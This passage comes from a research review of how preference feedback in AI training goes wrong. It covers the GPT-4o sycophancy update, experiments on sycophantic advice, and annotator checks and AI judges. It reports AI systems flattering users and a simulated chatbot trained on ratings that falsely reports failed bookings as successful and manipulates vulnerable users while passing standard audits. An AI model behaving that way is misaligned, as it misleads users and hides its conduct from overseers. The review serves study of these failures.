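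ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it named several joint causes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It reported no results from retraining the model without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from that reward.

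Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer rather than choosing between two. Their mood and the topic can skew that rating, whereas in a comparison of two answers to the same question, these influences affect both answers alike and largely cancel out. For example, a user who has just finished a thesis may give a thumbs-up to almost any reply. The incident is therefore evidence about training on user approval, but it doesn't test the Bradley–Terry model or the use of paid annotators.

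Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The results were favourable on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

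The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tended to prefer responses that agreed with them, a more agreeable model would score better on both. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches, and that poor behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

### People's preference for advice that takes their side

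In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI systems side with users and how this affects people. They first gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice that Reddit users and professional columnists had also answered. An AI judge recorded whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

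The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. In answers to the advice requests, people who took a clear position endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) with the same title gives rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models, with an average of 87%. The models' rate was thus about 48 points higher than the human rate, or 2.2 times as high.

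These rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. When those answers are included, the models explicitly endorsed the user's action 25% of the time on average, compared with 12% for people. The models were still about twice as likely to endorse it, although two of the 11 were at or near the human rate.

The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a dispute and the community judged that person to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. For example, one poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate of endorsement is zero only because the researchers picked posts with that verdict, so the 51% measures how often the models disagreed with Reddit's judgment.

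In three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, people received either a response that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic response changed average ratings, compared with the critical one.

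| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warmer tone did not significantly change how participants judged the dispute. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

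The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore compare support with criticism, and the criticism may account for some of the difference. The researchers also chose kinds of conflict in which either side might have a good case. Some participants probably had little to apologise for, so a drop in their willingness to apologise was not necessarily harmful. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because the community had judged the poster to be at fault. All three experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone reconciled.

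### Why approval is a poor measure of benefit

A user's preference is good evidence of benefit when the user can tell whether the system has helped. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can check that it works. There is no similar check when someone asks who was at fault in an argument, and the answer may change the standard they use to judge it. If they come away more convinced that they were right, they will probably find the advice perceptive.

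When participants in the live experiment wrote down their impressions of the chatbot, about 7% of those who had talked to the sycophantic version described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% for the critical version. Asking more people would not correct the ratings, because the people giving them did not notice the problem. Waiting would not necessarily help either. Hindsight feedback works when a buyer discovers that a television lacks a feature, but a person who never apologises doesn't find out how the apology would have gone.

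User approval is still informative. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a bereaved person may need sympathy more than an assessment. But users give the same click for comfort as for sound advice. A developer choosing between Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots would pick the sycophantic one whether the criterion was quality rating, trust or intention to return.

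Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a less extreme contrast and included a baseline model without special instructions. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Besides the baseline, they told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

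People in the discussions rated the objective persona lower than the baseline by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust, all on five-point scales. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline. With roughly 50 people per persona, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that extra flattery may add little approval once a model is already agreeable. In the email experiment, an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

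These findings do not show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmark questions, not in the conversations that participants rated, and the merits of a four-day week are a matter of opinion. Their instructions also changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree. Participants may have disliked how the objective persona expressed disagreement, in which case a more tactful version could be accurate and popular.

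### Training on users' reactions

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated how training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might affect a chatbot. The chatbot was an open model with 8 billion parameters, and other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then used the updated chatbot for the next round.

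Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to support harmful plans when users wanted support. In political conversations it agreed with extreme views. In a booking task, the software always returned an error that users could not see, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation failure involves the same incentive, but here the ratings came from simulated customers.

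The researchers also tested a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The majority could not outvote them, because training finds the best answer for each prompt separately. Suppose that harmful encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from the rest. If prompts do not reveal who is asking, its average reward is

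0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

and training suppresses it. If the prompt contains a clue, the reward is +1 wherever the clue appears, and training makes the behaviour more common there. Williams and colleagues had supplied such clues by having a language model write background details suggesting that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety training helped only a little. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data helped somewhat more, but in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

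The experiment shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and they acknowledge that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They argue only that a small minority of real users could plausibly behave this way. Later evidence supports part of the argument. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated sycophantic advice more highly, even though they had not been chosen for vulnerability, and OpenAI thinks that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified sycophancy in GPT-4o. Neither case shows a deployed system singling out vulnerable people.

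### Systems that change the preferences they learn from

The usual training methods treat preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens if the system's own actions can change them. In their model, θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The same action aₜ can then earn different rewards depending on whose judgement counts:

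total judged in the moment = Σ R(aₜ, as judged by θₜ)

total judged from the start = Σ R(aₜ, as judged by θ₀)

Their example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him five conspiracy theories scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, using his preferences at the time of each score. A system that maximises this total over more than two steps will therefore convert him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment.

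The same five steps earn −500 under Bob's original preferences, so a system that uses those preferences leaves him alone. But using the original preferences can cause a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer learned his preferences, the system would act to keep him believing in them. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient endorsed at the first session might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

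Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Some reward influence that the person might not want, and others are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. This is partly because the same scores can describe both good and bad influence. Bob's scores, for example, could equally describe someone who hates exercise until a coach persuades them to take it up. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will work, but they point out that people help their friends acceptably without one.

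A chatbot's incentive to change its users depends partly on how far into the future its training counts rewards. If training counts only the next rating, the system gains nothing by accepting a reward of −100 now to get more later. If training counts a whole conversation or the user's return next month, the system can gain by doing so. Carroll and colleagues consider a shorter time horizon only a partial remedy, because it can create other incentives to influence people.

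Laboratory evidence indicates that AI systems can change people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues saw such effects after one conversation. A review, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, describes work by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated interaction with AI amplified people's biases. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions, but a sycophantic chatbot changed their minds no more often than the other chatbots did. These experiments do not test whether training has taught a deployed chatbot to change people to get better ratings. That remains a conjecture supported by theory and simulation.

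### Robots that learn the wrong objective

The same gap between what people compare and what gets rewarded in training can make robots move dangerously. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks, using more than 52,000 comparisons for each. The labels came from a known true reward rather than human annotators, so there was no annotator bias. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

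| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so that 10 cm in front is +10, the mouth is 0 and 10 cm behind is −10. The correct reward falls as the distance |d| grows. But in most training examples the spoon approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal, and the reward model learned to favour a low d rather than a low |d|. The robot then moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, since −10 is lower than 0.

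The robot trained on the learned reward optimised it successfully, scoring 277 points under that reward compared with 124 for the properly trained robot. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129 respectively. The policy had found movements that were rare in the comparisons, and the reward model's high accuracy did not extend to them.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak safety check. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with more than 99% accuracy still produced bad policies, and that higher accuracy sometimes came with worse behaviour. Removing irrelevant information, such as joint angles, greatly improved a robot's performance on a reaching task, but developers often do not know in advance which information is irrelevant. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a similar example from a video game in which the coin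 that agents had to collect was always on the right, so they could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

All three of Tien and colleagues' tasks were simulations, so they show how the failure happens but not how often real robots hurt people. Such harm would be harder to undo than the harm from a bad chatbot answer, which a reader can ignore.

### How sycophantic current models are

Naveed and Fain provide some of the most recent measurements. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini was often sycophantic, but how much depended on the test:

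| Test | No special instructions | Told to prioritise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's view about language technology (50% is neutral) | 72% | 55% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a personal or social question | 50% | 20% |
| Clears both sides when each describes the same conflict | 25% | 19% |
| Judges work more favourably when the user says they like it (ties excluded) | 95% | 65% |
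| Has the right answer after repeated objections | 60% | 82% |
| Answers general-knowledge questions correctly | 54% | 53% |

A written instruction reduced sycophancy on every test with almost no loss of general knowledge. But users liked this more accurate version less, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores has a reason not to make it the default.

Some results look like progress. When asked only "are you sure?", GPT-5.4-mini changed its answer for the worse in at most 15% of cases, even when instructed to be strongly sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work by Laban and colleagues in which the same challenge changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models. The tasks differ, and the 46% is not limited to changes for the worse, so only part of the gap can count as improvement. GPT-5.4-mini was also less agreeable than some open models. It agreed with the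 user's stated opinion in 72% to 80% of cases on three sets of questions, while Yang and colleagues found averages of 92% to 94% on the same sets for three fully trained small open models. One of these, OLMo 3, rose from 82% to 94% after its preference training ended, so preference training did not cause that rise.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 tests of two OpenAI models gave more ambiguous results. Given statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the action in 14.5% of its replies and the newer GPT-5 in 4.4%. But GPT-5 also criticised the action less often, in 3.4% of replies against GPT-4o's 7.0%, because it mostly avoided taking a position. On ordinary requests for advice, GPT-5 gave explicit endorsement in 39% of replies and GPT-4o in 19%.

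Comparisons like these depend on details of the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* audits SycEval, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, and finds that it varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together. The paper also cites work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased their view as a question instead of an assertion. It repeats a concern that researchers usually rely on AI judges without checking whether people would call the same answers sycophantic. A fall in one score may therefore come from a change in the test, or from a model that resists one kind of pressure but gives in to another.

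### Evidence of harm outside the laboratory

The GPT-4o update is direct evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a company's tests and reach a very large number of people. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but did not report how many people it had harmed. Yang and colleagues mention more serious cases, including reinforced delusions and deaths, that led to lawsuits against the company. The lawsuits are allegations, and even a court finding that a chatbot contributed to a death would not show that training on user feedback caused the chatbot's behaviour.

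The review *Characterizing the spiral* cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. Endorsement may keep people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk for longer and give the chatbot more to endorse. The review presents the link between sycophancy and training on human feedback as a hypothesis.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* separates observed risks from expected ones for companion chatbots, which offer users friendship or romance. Researchers have observed emotional reliance among some heavy users and unsafe replies in conversations about mental health. Companies might also cause harm if they optimise these products for engagement instead of users' wellbeing, but the review describes these harms as hypotheses to test and priorities for audits.

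## Changing how comparisons are made and who makes them

A developer can deal with some of these errors before fitting any reward, by asking annotators better questions, helping them judge, or giving the work to an AI judge.

### Checking whether a label is stable

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks on whether an annotator's answer reflects a preference. The checks differ in what they can detect and how much they cost.

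| Check | What it can reveal | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a question in a later session | Answers with no settled opinion behind them | One label per repeat |
| Ask an equivalent question in other words | Answers that depend on wording | Writing variants and confirming that they mean the same |
| Show the options in random order | A habit of picking one side | Almost none |
| Ask several questions about one quality, and record who answered | Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | Records, statistical analysis and perhaps interviews |

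Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, because running every check on a whole dataset would be expensive. Suppose 40 annotators label 500 items each and 5% of the items are repeats. The 1,000 repeats are enough to measure self-agreement across the dataset to within about three percentage points, but each annotator has only 25 repeats, which leaves a margin of about 18 points. The developer can therefore use the check to judge whether the task produces stable answers, but not to decide which annotators to remove.

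Removing inconsistent annotators may be the wrong response, because the inconsistency is not limited to a few careless people. The median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart to 56% of the pairs of similar items they rated, and the median annotator in PluriHarms did so for 37%. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks. They suggest excluding or giving less weight to answers about content that nobody could have a preference about, such as a routine greeting, and rewriting questions whose wording changes the answer.

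### Who gets screened out

A developer can also screen annotators by how often they agree with the majority, but this method puts minority views most at risk. Suppose 30% of comparisons depend on a value that divides annotators 80 to 20, and all annotators share the same view on the other 70%. Suppose also that everyone follows their own view 90% of the time.

| | Agrees with the majority view | Agrees with own earlier answer |
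|---|---|---|
| Annotator in the 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Annotator in the 20% | 66% | 82% |

A rule that drops annotators who agree with the others less than 75% of the time removes the whole minority, even though its members answer just as carefully as everyone else. Checking whether annotators give the same answer when a question is repeated affects both groups equally.

Filtering for consistency on repeated questions still leaves a dataset of easy ones, because people waver most when there are good arguments on both sides. An annotator who happens to receive more hard questions also looks less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers already discard items with high disagreement as low quality, which loses some of the complex cases. Filtering for consistency also reportedly changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, because the more consistent annotators gave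 higher harm scores.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a gentler screen. They asked people to tag quotations from community meetings by theme, and mixed in test questions on which most earlier annotators had agreed (at least 13 of 15 for one set of quotations, and at least 15 of 20 for another). Failing such a question suggests inattention rather than an unusual opinion. However, someone who reads the easy items and guesses on the hard ones will still pass.

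### Ties, instructions and recruitment

When annotators must choose between two answers, those who are undecided get recorded as having a preference. Research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues found that adding an "I don't know" option to opinion surveys dramatically changes the distribution of answers. In pairwise feedback, the effect of such an option depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, 22 prefer B, and 18 see no difference but would pick A if forced because it is longer. A forced choice gives A 78% of the votes. If the 18 can say they are undecided, A's share is 73% when the developer discards their responses and 69% when the developer splits them evenly between the two answers.

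| Treatment of the undecided | Votes for A and B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | 78 and 22 | 1.27 |
| Discard their labels | 60 and 22 | 1.00 |
| Count half a vote for each answer | 69 and 31 | 0.80 |

Giving each answer half a vote makes sense if the annotator has compared them and finds them equally good, because that is evidence that they are close in quality. Discarding the comparison makes more sense if the annotator could not judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, offered both options, counting "no preference" as half a vote each way and dropping "can't tell" responses. However, tired annotators may use either button to avoid a difficult comparison.

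Clearer criteria address a different failure, in which annotators apply the same word to different qualities. OpenAI researchers McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that contractors comparing written reviews of computer code agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug to check the reviews against. The contractors also rated thoroughness and invented problems separately before giving an overall score, so they could record that a review was thorough but partly wrong. This kind of reference is rarely available for questions about tone or tact.

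Even the stated purpose of the task can change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. Asking annotators to choose "the answer you prefer" may therefore produce different labels from asking them to choose "the answer the system should give".

Broader recruitment aims to include the preferences of more kinds of people. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random pool of 40 annotators has a 13% chance of containing none of its members. A pool of 400 would contain about 20, but a reward model that averages everyone's choices would still give them only about 5% of the weight. For recruitment to help them, the developer also has to show annotators answers that differ in ways that matter to the group, and record who made each choice.

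If annotators answer the same question more than once, that record also shows whether an even split comes from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from general uncertainty. The developer might then offer each group its own answer, or ignore the pair if everyone is unsure. The record needs to identify each person only by an arbitrary code. Adding religion, politics or income lets a developer check how different groups fare, but it intrudes more on annotators' privacy.

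### Training people to fit the formula

If a choice model describes people badly, a developer can change the model or try to get people to choose in the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second option. They used the delivery game in which Knox and colleagues had compared two models, summed reward and regret, and tried to move people's choices towards each.

The researchers first displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it. This is a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate the reward would not need annotators. They then taught people to work out the quantity for themselves. In another experiment, they changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices by regret. Control groups saw "Which path do you prefer?"

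| Change | People per group | Fit to summed reward | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Better | Better |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Better | Better |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | Better | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly better | No significant change |

The lessons on regret did not carry over to the new game, in which people steered a spaceship. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning new rules tired them. Without training, people's choices were already close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

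In most of the experiments, the altered choices also led to a near-optimal policy more often. The exception was teaching people to choose by summed reward in the original game. Their choices matched the formula better, but the reward learned from them performed comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to how little summed-reward choices can reveal. Getting people to follow a preference model therefore helps little if the choices it predicts don't identify the objective.

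The wording of a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. This wording significantly shifted choices towards regret, which depends on the quality of the decision and not on luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. The delivery game almost guarantees this, because the researchers assigned the points and taught them to everyone. Participants had no personal stake that the training could have altered, so the experiments cannot show how the methods would affect annotators who have their own values.

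The claim is still convincing for some questions. Someone who wins the lottery gets a good outcome from what was probably a poor decision to buy a ticket. An annotator could rate the outcome and the decision differently without changing their mind, so a developer learns more by asking about one or the other than by asking "which do you prefer?" The claim is weaker when a developer tells annotators to disregard something they care about. If a company trains annotators to judge medical advice only on its accuracy, their labels will be more consistent, but a patient who also wanted kindness will find less of it in the system trained on those labels. A developer could test for this by asking people without this training whether they prefer that system.

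The method also currently has limited use for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training treats each answer as a single step, and the choice models they studied make the same predictions when there is only one step. They expect the method to matter more for long tasks.

### Users who label answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues propose that the relationship between the person who writes a prompt and the person who judges the answers may be a source of sycophancy. An annotator might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the annotator holds the same false belief. They call the second case self-agreement. It should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the prompt then contains the annotator's own belief. They conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce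 more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent annotators.

Suppose 20% of people hold a certain misconception. They choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30% of the time.

| Who labels | Votes for the agreeing answer | Fitted reward gap for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent annotators | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% | −0.41 |
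| Authors who hold the misconception | 80% | +1.39 |

Training on the independent labels would reduce agreement, and training on the authors' labels would increase it. If annotators favour agreement mainly out of kindness, independent annotators will favour it too, and separating the roles will help much less.

Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is consistent with it, as are the higher ratings people give to advice that takes their side, but neither compares how strangers and the people who wrote the prompts judge the same answers. A direct test would have both groups label the same pairs, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. PRISM already contains people's ratings of answers to their own prompts, so a researcher could start by asking strangers to rate those answers.

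Independent annotators must guess what the user wanted, while the user knows whether the answer solved the problem. Hindsight feedback relies on the user's knowledge. It would be reasonable to ask users whether a recipe worked and independent annotators whether a user was right in an argument.

### AI critics

An AI system can point out errors that annotators miss because they lack time or expertise. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers then trained CriticGPT on these rankings using RLHF. Because the bugs were known, contractors could check the critiques against them instead of judging by style.

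On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per critique. But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than people working alone.

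The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. Comparing the two figures does not isolate the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique might lower the rating of a good answer.

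In this 2024 work, the researchers did not train a policy on the assisted labels because doing so would have cost too much. They warned that critics could replace some human biases with new, consistent ones, which may do more harm in training than the scattered mistakes the critics remove.

People may also find it easier to judge a critique than an answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than an AI model at answering questions from a Chinese mathematics examination. When they criticised the model's answers, they were right 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the answers themselves. Judging critiques of critiques raised their accuracy further, but only to 56.3%.

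### Showing evidence without a verdict

The information an AI assistant shows people matters as much as whether they have an assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker that searched the web correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people correctly judged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and a majority vote of people reached 71.3%.

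The researchers gave different groups different parts of the checker's output on these difficult sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Quotations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A verdict with reasons helped more when the AI was right, but people also accepted its wrong verdicts, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no detectable difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

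The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of people. Unassisted accuracy on the whole set rose to 82.7%, quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with the AI's confidence made people less accurate. In the headline result, people with quotations handled the uncertain sentences and the AI handled the rest, for a total accuracy of 91.3%. Under the same arrangement, unassisted people had reached 89.3% in an earlier round and reached 90.3% with more practice, so practice may explain about half of the gain.

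Checking at this level is expensive. The first round took about 800 hours of paid work and produced about 20,000 ratings. The task was also to judge facts, so the ratings could be measured against trusted labels.

An assistant's influence is harder to notice on subjective questions. Schroeder and colleagues had 410 people tag quotations from community meetings, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without. People took 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People felt more confident with suggestions, adopted many of them, and produced a significantly different distribution of tags. They failed attention checks no more often with suggestions than without, so those checks would not have revealed the change.

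Schroeder and colleagues also found that the model's measured performance rose significantly when they evaluated its tagging against the altered labels. A developer who asks people to review an AI judge's labels, and then reports how well the judge agrees with those people, may largely be measuring the judge's influence on them.

### Replacing annotators with an AI judge

Having an AI judge make the comparisons avoids annotator fatigue and most of the cost. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for when this is justified. The judge passes if it matches the collective answers of a group of human annotators at least as well as an individual annotator does, with some leeway because the judge costs less. The paper recommends using experts for the group.

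The test suits questions with correct answers better than questions of value. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The judge therefore passes, even though its labels leave out the preference of the other 40%. The paper treats subjective tasks separately because minority opinions may matter in them. A judge can also pass by sharing the annotators' bias, for instance if both favour long answers.

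Even a very small model can do some of the labelling. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on a portion of the human comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset and had it label the rest. They weighted each new label by the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × [σ(score of winner − score of loser) − 0.5]

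An evenly matched pair gets a weight of 0, and a pair with a predicted preference probability of 75% gets 0.5. Larger models trained this way with 20% of the human labels, about 34,000, outperformed models trained with all of them. Much of the advantage may come from giving less weight to close pairs, where human labels are least stable. But the researchers ran each experiment once and used a reward model to score the results. If that reward model and the small annotator are both biased towards the same surface features, the scores will overstate how well the method works.

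Shapira and colleagues see their analysis of sycophancy as support for replacing human feedback with rules or AI oversight, to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But AI judges are biased too. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they favoured flattery far more than people did, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured emojis more than Chatbot Arena users did. Both AI judges and people favour lists and bold type.

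Work cited by Schroeder and colleagues shows that the order of the options also affects AI judges' verdicts. A developer can run each comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same. This doubles the number of comparisons, and it does not correct a judge's bias towards text resembling its own. The risk of that bias is greater when the same family of models writes and judges the answers, and a developer can reduce it by using a judge from another family.

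An AI judge's biases partly overlap with people's. People who check a sample of the judge's labels can catch biases they don't share, as with flattery, but will approve labels that reflect a bias they do share, as with bold type.

### Written principles and scoring criteria

Developers have given judges increasingly specific instructions. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles. The judge reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. Its choice then replaces the human annotator's.

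More recent methods write separate criteria for every prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 read each prompt, before any model had answered it, and produce a weighted list of what a good answer should do. Another model turned exact requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and separately gives the whole answer a score out of ten. The reward is

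R = (criteria score + share of programs passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

where all three parts run from 0 to 1 and α sets the weight of the overall impression. If a prompt has no exact requirements, the middle term drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

Suppose someone asks for a condolence letter of at most 100 words. The criteria are to acknowledge the loss (weight 3), offer specific help (weight 2) and avoid stock phrases (weight 1). A letter that meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67. If it also stays within the word limit and gets 7 out of 10 overall, its reward at α = 1 is (0.67 + 1 + 0.7)/3 = 0.79.

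The method needs no human comparisons. On a standard test of how well reward models rank answers, it raised one judge's score from 80.0 to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of a specially trained reward model. Four models trained with it on 13,000 prompts gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test whether a model follows exact instructions. The other three measure open-ended writing and conversation, which AI models usually score, so the gains there may partly reflect tastes that AI judges share.

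Weng and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers find written criteria, AI judges and automatic checks useful in training. But according to Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, developers still use human input to train AI judges and human judgements to evaluate them.

### Who decides what counts as good

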